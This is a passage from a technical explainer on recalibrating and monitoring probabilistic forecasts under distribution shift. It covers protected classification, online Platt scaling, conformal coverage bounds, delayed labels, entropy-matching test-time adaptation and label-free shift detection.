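| 90° | 0.0806 | 0.0452 | 1.525 | 1.071 |

Temperature scaling increased the average calibration error from 0.0435 to 0.0488, whereas protection reduced it to 0.0287. There is no result for upright test images, so we can't subtract the effect of ordinary recalibration. But the reduction in calibration error grew from 0.005 at 10° of rotation to 0.035 at 90°, which suggests most of the benefit at large angles came from correcting for the shift. Protection hardly changed the log loss for small rotations.

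### Comparison with online Platt scaling

Platt scaling, a standard recalibration method, uses the same functions as Cox but fits α and β to held-out data. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) instead updates both parameters after every label, so they are not limited to nine combinations.

One of their simulations shows why this freedom can matter. The input drifts upwards from around 0 to around 24, and the probability of a positive label alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 every five units of input, so the shift is purely covariate shift. A model trained on the first 1,000 cases is accurate there, but by the end of the stream its forecasts are the opposite of the truth. Online Platt scaling learned a negative β and reversed them. The Composite Jumper could not have done so with its usual functions, since they all have a positive β. Halfway through the drift, the model's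 peaks and troughs did not line up with the true ones, and online Platt scaling could do little more than make the forecasts less confident, because no function of p alone can recover information about the input that p does not contain.

Gupta and Ramdas add two further corrections:

- **Tracking** sorts the forecasts into ten bins and replaces each forecast with the average of the earlier labels in its bin. If 85% of the cases with forecasts between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, the next forecast in this bin becomes 0.85.
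- **Hedging** instead chooses at random between neighbouring values in a way that guarantees approximate calibration in the long run, even if an opponent picks the labels.

They tested these methods on four real datasets with artificial covariate drift. To create the drift, they sorted one bank's customers by age, credit customers by sex, another bank's customers by location and fetal heart recordings by acceleration, with some noise in the order. Petej ran protected classification on the same data, using three types of classifier. The table shows the average calibration error, computed here from the share of positive labels in ten bins of forecasts.

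| Method | Bank and credit | Churn and fetal health |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| Platt scaling, fitted once | 0.036 | 0.085 |
| Protected base model | 0.033 | 0.056 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Online Platt scaling with hedging | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Online Platt scaling with tracking | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| Protected Venn-ABERS | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| Online Platt scaling with hedging, protected | 0.009 | 0.018 |

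The row for Platt scaling fitted once helps separate the effect of recalibration from that of adaptation. On the bank and credit data, one early recalibration did almost as well as protecting the base model, so there is little sign that protection's continual updating helped. On the other two datasets, early recalibration helped little and protection helped clearly more, so most of protection's gain came from adapting to the drift.

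Protection alone was nevertheless worse than online Platt scaling on both pairs of datasets, probably because the choice of functions is coarse. The Composite Jumper can use only α = 0 or α = 1, even when the best value is 0.4, and its capital tends to collect in whichever account has done better instead of staying split between the two.

Protection was more useful when added to another calibration method. It halved the error of online Platt scaling with hedging on both pairs of datasets. Protected Venn-ABERS also did well, but without results for Venn-ABERS alone, we can't tell how much protection contributed.

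A low calibration error also doesn't guarantee resolution. When Gupta and Ramdas applied hedging without a model to hourly rain data from Pittsburgh, it ended up giving every case a 35% chance of rain, like the climatological forecaster. They therefore checked whether their methods preserved the forecasts' ability to separate cases, and the loss was negligible on most of the datasets. Petej gives no such check for the combinations with protection.

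In a last set of experiments, Petej protected eight algorithms that already learn from every new label. The log loss fell for all eight on both datasets. On the phishing dataset, the average log loss fell from 0.260 to 0.238. On the other dataset, most of the average gain came from one poorly performing algorithm, and the remaining seven improved by less than 0.03 each.

### Use by other researchers

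Petej helped develop the method, so his results are not an independent replication. Neither study was published in a journal. The original method appeared as a three-page poster in the 2021 conference proceedings, and Petej's paper came out in a 2026 volume of essays dedicated to Gammerman.

Other researchers have built on the regression version. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) combines that version's bets with a method for adapting a classifier without test labels. This is a new method with a different source of feedback, so we can't judge the Composite Jumper by its results. Petej suggests using protection to calibrate a language model's probabilities for output tokens, the pieces of text it generates one at a time, but leaves the experiment to future work.

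## What does the correction guarantee, and what can it cost?

In *Adaptive calibration for binary classification*, Vovk, Petej and Gammerman (2021) compare protection to an insurance policy. If the base model turns out to need no correction, the bets only add noise to its forecasts. The premium is the amount by which the protected model's total log loss then exceeds the base model's. Vovk calls the largest possible premium, over all finite data sequences, the "price of protection".

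### A price that does not grow with the data

The logarithm of the bettor's capital equals the total log loss that the correction saves, so a lower bound on the capital limits how much loss the correction can add. The Mean Jumper's capital never falls below 1/4, because one of its four Simple Jumpers never bets, so the correction can add at most ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats in total. This bound holds for any number of labels, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Over 1,000 labels, it averages 0.0014 nats per label.

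A single Simple Jumper with J = 0.01 has no such floor. When the model is correct, its capital after a million outcomes is typically 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, which corresponds to about 3,960 nats of extra loss.

The same reasoning works for any betting strategy. If a bettor holds back a share π and the rest of her money grows by the factor A, her capital is π + (1 − π)A. The correction can then add at most ln(1/π) to the total log loss, and holding money back shrinks any reduction in log loss by at most ln(1/(1 − π)). With a reserve of one half, as in the Composite Jumper, both limits are 0.69 nats. With a reserve of 99%, the correction can add at most 0.01 nats, but the reserve can shrink the reduction by up to 4.6 nats. The larger reserve also delays the correction, because the active money has to grow 99-fold to equal it. At 0.015 nats per label, the best possible rate in the 80% version of the two-group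 example, that takes about 300 labels.

The bound applies to the protected model's total excess loss since the first label. A bettor whose capital has reached 10¹⁵ can later lose nearly all of it, and over that later period the protected model could do up to 36 nats worse than the base model without breaking the bound. Redistribution limits such reversals. In a Simple Jumper with J = 0.01, the account that doesn't bet starts every round with at least 1/300 of the capital and then loses at most 0.67% of its balance per round to redistribution. Over any 1,000 consecutive labels, the protected model's loss can therefore exceed the base model's by at most 12.4 nats, however large the earlier gains were.

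### Keeping up with the best correction

A cap on the damage doesn't promise any benefit. For that, Vovk and colleagues compare the Jumper with the best sequence of calibrating functions that someone could have chosen in hindsight. If there are m functions and n labels, and the sequence switches function k times, the protected model's total log loss exceeds that of the sequence by at most

ln m + k ln(m − 1) + k ln(1/J) + (n − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − J)).

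This follows from viewing the Jumper's capital as a weighted average over imaginary bettors, one for each possible sequence. A sequence with k switches has weight

(1/m) · (J/(m − 1))ᵏ · (1 − J)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹,

since it starts with one of m functions, moves to one of the m − 1 others at each switch and stays put the rest of the time. The average is at least this weight times that bettor's capital, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

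For 5 functions, 10,000 labels, one switch and J = 0.01, the four terms are 1.6, 1.4, 4.6 and 100.5, or about 108 nats in total. Nearly all of it comes from the 9,998 steps without a switch, because the method assigns a jump probability of 0.01 to each of them. The published algorithm does slightly better because a jump draws from all five functions and may land on the current one. Counting those jumps as stays reduces the total to about 88 nats.

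An operator who doesn't know how often to expect a switch can average the algorithm over all jumping rates between 0 and 1. The bound becomes

ln m + k ln(m − 1) + (k + 1) ln n,

which is about 21 nats in the same case.

Either bound guarantees an improvement over the base model only if the best sequence of bets saves more than the bound adds. Over 10,000 labels, the bound adds 0.011 nats per label for the fixed rate and 0.002 for the averaged one. Suppose the mix in the two-group example changes from 50% to 80% after 5,000 labels, and the bettor has five linear bets with slopes −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Switching from slope 0 to slope 0.5 at the right moment would save about 74 nats on average. The fixed-rate bound then guarantees no improvement, while the averaged one guarantees an expected saving of at least 52 nats. Over a year of daily labels, the averaged bound adds 15 nats, or 0.04 per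 day. That is small next to the 0.22 nats a day that the operator whose forecasts are too narrow could save, but more than the two-group correction could ever save.

These are worst cases, and results on real data can be better. On the Bank Marketing calls, Vovk and colleagues used five functions of the form p + θp(1 − p) with J = 0.01, and protection reduced the total loss by 2,117 nats over 35,211 calls. The bound for one switch is 361 nats, so no sequence of these functions with a single switch could have reduced the loss by more than 2,478 nats. The Jumper therefore achieved at least 85% of the largest reduction possible with one switch. But the base model was easy to improve. Cutting off the forest's probabilities at 0.1 and 0.9, instead of the 0.01 and 0.99 used in the later experiment, lowered its total loss in decimal logarithms from 7185.1 to 5684.1 before any betting. Protection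 then lowered it to 4764.8, a smaller reduction than the cut-off alone produced.

### Lower log loss with worse forecasts

All these bounds concern total log loss. They don't imply calibration within groups, as the pooled correction in the two-group example showed. They also don't imply a lower loss under any other score. Vovk reports that protection reduced the CRPS on the Boston house prices, but this is an empirical result on one dataset.

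Log loss and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast and the 0 or 1 label) are both proper, but they can rank forecasts differently. Suppose a third of cases are type A, with a true probability of 10% and a base forecast of 1%, and the rest are type B, with a true probability of 30% and a correct forecast of 30%. Of the nine Cox functions in the Composite Jumper, the one with α = 0 and β = 0.5 has the lowest expected log loss on this mixture by a clear margin, so the capital would concentrate on that function.

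| | Type A | Type B | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 10% | 30% | |
| Base forecast | 1% | 30% | |
| Protected forecast | 9.1% | 39.6% | |
| Change in log loss, in nats | −0.144 | +0.020 | −0.035 |
| Change in Brier score | −0.0080 | +0.0091 | +0.0034 |

Log loss penalizes a forecast of 1% very heavily when the event happens, so the gain from repairing type A outweighs the damage to type B. The Brier score penalizes extreme forecasts less, and it gets worse overall.

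The correction can also make decisions worse. Suppose each case is a bank customer, and a call is profitable on average only if the chance of a sale is above 35%. The bank correctly calls nobody when it uses the base forecasts, but with the protected forecasts it calls every customer of type B and loses money on average.

The correction can also reduce interval coverage. In the two-group example, when 80% of inputs equal 1, the base model's central 80% interval covers exactly 80% of outcomes. The right slope is 0.6, but a Simple Jumper with a low jumping rate moves towards slope 1, the best of its three accounts. At slope 1, the corrected forecast still has a lower log loss than the base model, but its central 80% interval covers only 78.4% of outcomes.

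### Calibration on any sequence

Online Platt scaling has a bound of the same kind as the switching bounds. Gupta and Ramdas compare its total log loss with that of the best fixed pair of parameters satisfying α² + β² ≤ B². If all base forecasts lie between 0.01 and 0.99, one version's loss exceeds the best pair's by at most 22B ln(BT) after T labels. With B = 1, one of the pairs leaves the forecasts unchanged, so the bound also limits the harm relative to the base model, to about 203 nats for 10,000 labels. The Composite Jumper's limit is only 0.69 nats, but the bound for online Platt scaling covers a continuum of corrections instead of nine.

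Neither bound guarantees calibration. Gupta and Ramdas point out that even the best Platt correction is miscalibrated for some distributions. If an opponent chooses the labels, no forecaster who commits to a single probability can guarantee it either, because the opponent can make the event happen whenever the forecast is at most 50% and prevent it otherwise. The bound on the protected model's extra loss still holds in this case. With half of the capital in reserve, the model's total loss is at most ln 2 above the base model's. But the protected model loses at least ln 2 on every label, so the base model must do almost as badly.

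Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can stay calibrated in the long run against any opponent by randomising its forecasts, provided that the opponent knows the probability of each forecast but not which one was drawn. The hedging version of online Platt scaling uses this method with bins of width w, and its expected calibration error after T labels is at most w/2 + 2/(w√T) on any sequence. With ten bins, this bound is 0.25 after 10,000 labels and 0.07 after a million. The errors measured on the four drifting datasets were far smaller, so the theorem explains little of that performance.

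Because the method randomises, two identical customers may receive different probabilities. It may also lose resolution. For ten bins and 10,000 labels, the theorem allows a loss of 0.20 on a scale whose range is at most 0.25, although the observed loss under drift was around 0.005. The tracking version avoids randomness but has no calibration guarantee. For continuous outcomes, *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* provides guarantees on both calibration and regret, the excess loss over the comparison forecasts.

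### Coverage on any sequence

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees something narrower. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the nominal miss rate of a prediction interval after every label. For a target of 10%, the rule is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(0.1 − missₜ),

where aₜ is the current nominal miss rate and missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't. With γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the rate from 10% to 9.55%, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 10.05%.

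If aₜ falls below 0, the interval is the whole real line, which can't miss, so aₜ rises again. If aₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so aₜ falls. This keeps aₜ between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total change after T labels is γ times the difference between 0.1T and the number of misses, so this difference can never exceed (0.9 + γ)/γ, or 181 misses for γ = 0.005. That limit is too loose to be useful after a year of daily forecasts, but after 10,000 labels it keeps the miss rate within about 1.8 percentage points of the target. A larger γ tightens the limit but makes the intervals less steady.

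The coverage proof for adaptive conformal inference doesn't depend on the quality of the intervals. A method that issues the whole real line nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time has exactly 90% coverage and is useless. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) uses this freedom to rebuild the intervals in a different way, and the guarantee still holds as long as the update rule stays the same. Adaptive conformal inference also controls only one interval per forecast, whereas protection corrects the whole distribution.

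Coverage can be correct over the long run even if it is poor for long periods, although in practice the method often adapts quickly. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility and measured coverage over moving two-year windows. On four stocks they selected because fixed conformal intervals had clearly failed, the adaptive intervals' coverage stayed as close to 90% as it would have if misses were independent. Their theoretical bound on short-term coverage relied on strong assumptions, including that the amount of shift is known. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes the need to know the amount of shift, but its result gives a bound on local coverage only if coverage varies smoothly with the nominal rate.

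Tight control of the miss rate distorts good intervals even when the data distribution is stable. Perfect 90% intervals on independent data produce 1,000 misses in 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. With γ = 0.05, adaptive conformal inference always keeps the count within 19 of 1,000, so it has to widen good intervals after too many chance misses and narrow them after too few. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study methods that must keep the miss rate after T predictions within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every sequence. They show that for β up to 1/2, such a method can still track perfect intervals on independent data about as well as ordinary conformal prediction, with a total disagreement of order √T. For larger β, the disagreement must grow at least like T^β. Adaptive conformal inference with a constant step has β =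 1. Gui and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses ordinary conformal intervals and overrides them only when the miss rate is about to leave the allowed range.

### Testing a correction fixed in advance

An operator sometimes knows which correction she wants before any new labels arrive, for example because an engineer has recalibrated an instrument. Choi's test for this case multiplies her capital by the ratio of the corrected density to the base density at each outcome. Suppose the base forecast of daily peak demand has mean 30 GW and standard deviation 2 GW, and the correction moves the mean to 31 GW. A peak of 33 GW multiplies the capital by 1.87. If the correction is exactly right, the log of the capital grows by an average of 0.125 nats a day, and the capital reaches 20 after about 24 days.

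If the base model is right for every input, the expected factor is 1 whatever the input. The 5% limit on false confirmation therefore holds for any inputs, even those an experimenter chooses after seeing earlier outcomes. For the same reason, a pure covariate shift produces no evidence for the correction. But if the base model is right only on average, as in the two-group example with equal groups, a covariate shift alone can confirm a correction. Choi lists errors in the fitted base model among the method's limitations.

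Confirmation also shows only how the correction compares with the base forecast. The capital grows on average whenever the corrected forecast is closer to the truth than the base forecast in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a correction to 31 GW gains if the true mean is anything above 30.5 GW. Even a correction that is no better than the base forecast can be confirmed. In one simulation, Choi proposed a shift of the mean twice as large as the real one, which has the same expected log loss as no correction. The capital still reached the threshold within 200 outcomes in 81.8% of runs.

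The real distribution may match neither forecast. Choi proves that the 5% limit still holds for every wrong target under which the average factor is at most 1. This condition is linear in the target distribution, so these targets form a half-space with the base forecast on its boundary. For the correction to 31 GW, the half-space contains every normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 GW and a mean below 30 GW. It excludes the normal distribution with a mean of 30 GW and a standard deviation of 3 GW, where the average factor is 1.17. The expected log factor is still negative there, so the capital shrinks in the long run, but a few very high peaks could raise it above the threshold first. In a similar simulation, where only the variance had grown, a correction of the mean passed in 14.1% of runs. The limit isn't guaranteed even for targets close to the base forecast, because some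 distributions arbitrarily close to it lie outside the half-space.

A crossing therefore doesn't identify the cause of the change. Choi tested a correction that multiplied the variance by 1.8 on data whose mean had shifted by roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation and whose variance had not changed. The test confirmed the variance correction in 97.2% of 5,000 runs of up to 200 outcomes each, after a median of 36 outcomes. The bet gains from larger squared distances from the old mean, and a shift of the mean increases these just as a larger spread does. Widening the forecasts lowered the expected log loss by 0.066 nats per outcome, but moving their mean would have lowered it by 0.31.

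If the operator divides her capital among several corrections in advance and the total reaches 20, she has evidence against the base model but no 5% guarantee for whichever correction did best. The same limit applies to protection because it changes its bets as it learns. Its capital measures how well the whole series of corrected forecasts has done, so a high value doesn't confirm the correction in use today.

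A small but real change may not be worth acting on, so Choi replaces the base forecast in the ratio with the forecast for the largest tolerable shift. In a simulation with a tolerated shift of 0.25 and an alarm designed for 0.55, the test raised an alarm in 3.9% of runs when the true shift was 0.25, in 27.1% at 0.35, in 83.0% at 0.45 and in 99.6% at 0.55. The 5% limit holds for every shift up to the tolerated one, as long as only the mean has moved.

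## What can be done when labels arrive late or never?

Computing a PIT requires the outcome, and in the examples so far nearly every label has arrived before the next forecast. The grid operator, for instance, learns each day's peak the next morning. But a bank may wait two years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it finds out only about the loans it granted. A company that classifies photographs may never learn the true classes.

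### Betting on delayed labels

Suppose each label arrives only after the model has issued d more forecasts. The test remains valid if the bettor chooses each bet using only labels she has already seen. Under a correct model, the next PIT is uniform given all earlier outcomes, including those she has not yet seen. Each bet therefore multiplies her capital by 1 in expectation, so her capital is still a test martingale.

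The forecast must be right even for someone who already has the missing labels. This is plausible for loans to unrelated borrowers, but not for forecasts several days ahead, because Tuesday's demand helps to predict Wednesday's. In the extreme case, two neighbouring PITs are always equal. The betting factor 1 + (u − 0.5) has an expected value of 1 for each PIT, but the product of the two factors then has an expected value of 1 + 1/12 ≈ 1.083. The remedy is to use separate bettors and a higher alarm threshold, as for the inflation forecasts.

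Late labels also delay the correction. If d = 30 and the mean of a normal outcome jumps by one standard deviation, the first 31 forecasts after the jump are uncorrected. The best correction would have reduced the expected log loss by 0.5 nats per forecast, or 15.5 nats in total.

The protected model's extra loss can also grow before the first label arrives. Suppose half of the capital is held in reserve and the other half is placed on the bet 1 + (u − 0.5). If the first 31 forecasts are made before any label arrives and their PITs all turn out to be close to 0, each protected forecast loses ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29 nats more than the base forecast, for a total of 8.9 nats. Without a delay, the reserve would limit the total extra loss to 0.69 nats.

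The operator can restore a fixed limit on extra loss by running d + 1 interleaved copies of the strategy. The first copy handles forecasts 1, d + 2, 2d + 3 and so on, and the second handles forecasts 2, d + 3, 2d + 4 and so on. When a copy's turn comes, the label for its previous forecast has already arrived, so each copy works as if there were no delay. The copies' extra losses add up, so the limit is d + 1 times that of a single copy. For d = 30, the Mean Jumper's limit rises from 1.39 to 43 nats.

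The bound relative to the best sequence of corrections also gets worse. In the example with 10,000 labels, five linear bets and one switch, the averaged bound was about 21 nats. With d = 9, ten copies get 1,000 labels each, and their bounds add up to about 168 nats. The best sequence would have saved only 74 nats, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

Every copy can use all the labels that have arrived to choose its bets, as long as each copy keeps its own capital account. This works because a copy's reserve limits its loss whatever bets it makes.

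### Comparing successive forecasts of one event

Forecasters often revise a forecast several times before the outcome is known. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, test these revisions with synthetic PITs. They draw a random value from the newer forecast and evaluate the older forecast's distribution function at that value. Suppose the operator's Monday forecast for Friday's peak has a mean of 30 GW and a standard deviation of 2 GW, and Tuesday's forecast for the same peak has a mean of 31 GW and a standard deviation of 1.5 GW. If the draw from Tuesday's forecast is 31.4 GW, the synthetic PIT is Φ(1.4/2) ≈ 0.76.

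If each forecast is correct given everything the forecaster knew, and she forgets nothing, the older forecast is the average of all the newer forecasts that might have followed it. A random draw from the newer forecast therefore follows the older forecast's distribution, so the synthetic PIT is uniform. Wilkinson and Ferro prove that all the synthetic PITs for an event, together with the ordinary PIT of the last forecast, are independent and uniform. A bettor can therefore start betting before the event takes place. News on Tuesday may change the forecasts for both Friday and Saturday, so the bettor should average her betting factors over events whose forecasts are revised on the same day instead of multiplying them.

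In one of their examples, the outcome is a sum of independent standard normal steps, revealed one at a time, but the forecaster believes each step has a standard deviation of 2. Her forecast means are correct, so her revisions pass the usual check that they average zero and are uncorrelated. The synthetic PITs reveal the error, but only weakly. With ten steps, the nine synthetic PITs provide a total of 0.10 nats of evidence, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary PIT. An ideal bettor would need about 31 events to detect the error from revisions alone, compared with 9 or 10 from outcomes alone.

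Wilkinson and Ferro stress that synthetic PITs mainly test whether the forecasts are consistent with one another. A forecaster who never changes her forecast gets perfectly uniform synthetic PITs, however wrong it is. They also construct three forecasts for which both neighbouring pairs pass but the first and third fail when compared directly, so more distant pairs are worth checking too.

### When only some cases get a label

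A bank that lends only to applicants with a forecast default risk below 20% is selecting on the input. If nothing else about the outcome affects its decision, then

P(U ≤ p | X = x, loan granted) = P(U ≤ p | X = x) = p

for a correct model, so the PITs of the granted loans are uniform. This remains true if the bank tightens its rule after a run of defaults, because the rule may depend on past outcomes, like the choice of inputs in Choi's test.

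The PITs need not stay uniform if labelling depends on the outcome in some other way. Take 1,000 applicants, each with a correct forecast default risk of 10%:

| Loans with a known outcome | Defaults | Repaid | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A random half | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Those granted after an interview | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| Those settled after one year | 50 | 300 | 14.3% |

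In the third row, a loan officer uses interviews that the model doesn't see to reject half of the future defaulters and a tenth of the others. The model now looks too pessimistic, and an ideal bettor raises an alarm after about 265 loans. Protection would lower the forecasts towards 5.8%. If the bank then stopped interviewing because the corrected forecasts were so low, 10% of its borrowers would default.

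The fourth row shows how delay can cause selection. All the loans run for two years, and half of the defaults occur in the first year. A third of the good borrowers repay early, while the rest are still paying. An ideal bettor gains about 3.2 nats of evidence from the 350 settled loans, enough for a false alarm. The bank can avoid this by waiting until each loan reaches the two-year mark to count it, even if it was settled earlier.

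Let r(u) be the chance that a case with PIT u gets a label. If the model is correct, the labelled PITs have the density r(u)/∫₀¹ r(v) dv. A bettor will learn this selection pattern as if it were an error in the model.

Selection on the input can also mislead the operator if her model is right only on average. In the two-group example with equal groups, suppose 80% of the labels come from input 1. The labelled PITs then have the density 1 + 0.6(u − 0.5), even though the PITs of all cases together are uniform. If she knows each case's chance of getting a label, she can correct for this by weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its chance, but this can't correct for inputs that never get a label.

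### Recalibrating with old labels

If only the distribution of inputs has changed, the operator can correct the forecasts without target labels by weighting the source PITs, as in the two-group example. Her recalibration map sends each v to the weighted share of source PITs that are at most v. In that example, the map's slope at u is 1 + 0.6(u − 0.5), which is the correct bet for the target.

Wang and colleagues build an unweighted map of this kind for models that output samples. They correct the location and spread of the samples on one held-out dataset, then compute n PITs on another. Their map sends v to (1 + the number of PITs that are at most v)/(n + 1), with a small adjustment for the finite number of samples. The calibration guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, so it does not hold under covariate shift unless the operator adds weights.

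The weighted map needs a large source sample. With 1,000 source labels in the two-group example, the estimate at v = 0.9 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The correction is only 2.7 points, so chance error could easily cancel much of the benefit. The map is also wrong if the relation between input and label has changed, and unlabelled data cannot rule this out.

Suppose each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label always equals the input before a change and its opposite afterwards. The inputs have the same distribution before and after, so any alarm rule based on inputs alone is equally likely to raise an alarm in both cases.

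A rule with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore has at most a 5% chance of detecting this change, even with unlimited data. The model's predictions and confidence don't help, because a fixed model computes them from the inputs. Label-free methods need an assumption about how changes in the inputs relate to changes in the labels.

### Matching the entropy of a classifier

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using unlabelled inputs. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (Corrales and Ríos Insua, 2026) states that the vast majority of such methods minimise the entropy of the model's predictions. The entropy, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ over the class probabilities pₖ, is low when the model is confident. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) motivates this approach by explaining that many shifts make a classifier less confident without changing the class it predicts. But a classifier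 can also reach zero entropy by giving every input the same class with probability 1.

In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) instead try to restore the distribution of entropies that the classifier had on source data. They call their method POEM. It first estimates the distribution function Fₛ of these entropies from unlabelled source images, then processes each new image in five steps:

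1. Predict the class and compute the entropy Z of the prediction.
2. Compute the PIT of the entropy, u = Fₛ(Z).
3. Bet 1 + ε(u − 0.5) against uniformity, with a slope ε learned from earlier images.
4. Apply the map from Vovk's protection, Q(u) = u − (ε/2) · u(1 − u), and convert the result back into a target entropy, Fₛ⁻¹(Q(u)).
5. Adjust the classifier's normalisation layers, a small subset of its parameters, to move the entropy towards this target.

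If blurred images make the classifier too uncertain, u tends to be high and the slope becomes positive. With ε = 1, the target for an entropy at the 90th percentile of the source distribution is the 85.5th percentile. Unlike protection, which would change only the forecast, POEM changes the classifier itself.

Bar, Shaer and Romano tested POEM on ImageNet-C at the highest level of corruption. The table gives the accuracy of a vision transformer and a ResNet50, each averaged over 15 types of corruption. EATA was the most accurate of the four existing methods tested.

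| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 51.7% | 31.4% |
| EATA | 64.1% | 38.6% |
| POEM, entropy matching only | 60.6% | 32.5% |
| POEM, with filter | 67.4% | 38.9% |

The filter skips images with high entropy and gives more weight to confident predictions. EATA also filters images, so POEM's advantage comes from combining the filter with entropy matching. On ResNet50, entropy matching alone added only about one point.

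POEM also made ResNet50 less accurate on some types of corrupted images, which the averages don't show. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 21.6% on images with artificial snow and from 18.6% to 9.1% on elastically distorted images, and it fell slightly under defocus blur and frost. POEM did better on clean images, where the model already worked well. It left ResNet50's calibration error at 0.024, while TENT, a standard entropy-minimisation method, raised it to 0.089.

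POEM assumes that target images are corrupted versions of source images, so the original entropies are the right goal. Under other covariate shifts, that goal can be wrong. After the covariate shift in the clinic example, the model's probabilities were still correct, but their average entropy fell from 0.54 to 0.45 nats because patients who cannot smell are easier to diagnose. Entropy matching would make the model less confident than it should be. Bar, Shaer and Romano warn that label shift can also trigger unnecessary adaptation. If the labels flip but the inputs stay the same, the entropies don't change, so POEM would not detect the shift.

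Adaptation also complicates the test, because once POEM has updated the classifier, the entropies can change even if the data have not. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines this difficulty for conformal martingales, which require exchangeable scores. The operator could run the test on a frozen copy of the model, but this would not show whether the adaptation had worked.

POEM also treats its estimate of Fₛ as exact, a problem that the safety margin of Shaer and colleagues addresses only for detection. The error in this estimate was probably small in the ImageNet experiments. With about 12,500 reference images, an ideal bettor would typically need around 75,000 new images before the error caused a false alarm.

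Some recent work uses whatever labels are available. *WISE-ATTA* studies when an adapting model should request labels under a limited labelling budget. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) points out that models forecasting data that vary over space and time can use labels from earlier test periods to optimise the real objective instead of a substitute such as entropy.

### Estimating errors without labels

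A label-free monitor can also focus on cases that are likely to have large errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model on labelled source data to predict the first model's error from the input. They then set one threshold that defines a large true error and another above which they flag a predicted error. They choose both thresholds to catch as many large errors as possible while ensuring that fewer than 20% of flagged source cases have small true errors. After deployment, they use a confidence sequence to track the share of cases that are flagged.

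The version used in the main experiments raises an alarm when the share of flagged cases is higher than in the source data by more than the margins for sampling error and an optional tolerance. It therefore tests for a particular covariate shift, towards inputs on which the model used to do badly. A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged can trigger it only by chance.

The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of all cases that are flagged but have small errors does not rise above its source level. The operator cannot check this without labels. Suppose 10% of source cases are flagged, and 8% of all source cases are both flagged and have large errors, so 2% are flagged but have small errors. If the flagged share rises to 20% and the additional cases all have small errors, that 2% becomes 12%, and an alarm triggered by the rise is false. Amoukou and colleagues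 don't claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but any violations in their experiments were small.

The monitor can work even when the second model is quite inaccurate. In tests with artificial shifts on four tabular datasets, the second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the errors, but the monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that simply averaged the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

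Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained income classifiers on 2014 US census data, one for each state and Puerto Rico, and tested each on the other regions and on data up to 2018. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 1.9% false alarms, while averaging the predicted errors detected only 1%. An alarm from this monitor is a good reason to collect labels, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

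### How many fresh labels are enough?

The number of labels needed depends on the smallest error the operator wants to detect. The table shows roughly how many labels an ideal bettor needs to reach a capital of 20.

| Error in the forecast | Labels |
|---|---|
| Mean off by 0.1 standard deviations | 600 |
| Mean off by 0.25 standard deviations | 96 |
| True standard deviation 10% larger than stated | 310 |
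| True standard deviation 25% larger than stated | 52 |
| Event with a forecast of 10% happens 12% of the time | 1,400 |
| Event with a forecast of 10% happens 15% of the time | 245 |
| Event with a forecast of 10% happens 20% of the time | 67 |

In practice, a bettor must also learn which bet to make. Each parameter she learns from n labels reduces her log-wealth by roughly ½ ln n nats. For an event that happens 15% of the time instead of 10%, this raises the number of labels needed from 245 to about 500. A service that labels 50 random cases a day would collect them in ten days, plus any delay.

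Random sampling prevents the outcome from influencing which cases get a label, but it is inefficient for small groups. In the two-group example, an ideal bettor needs about 70 labels from the group with input 0 to detect the error there. If that group makes up 20% of cases, she would have to label about 350 random cases to get them. If she can see the inputs first, she can request 70 labels from the group, and the test remains valid because the selection depends only on the input.

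Showing that a model is well calibrated can take more labels than detecting a large error. Suppose the operator wants to estimate the share of outcomes that exceed the model's 90th percentile. For a single check with 95% confidence, she needs about 380 labels to get within 3 percentage points of the true share, and about 3,500 to get within 1 point.
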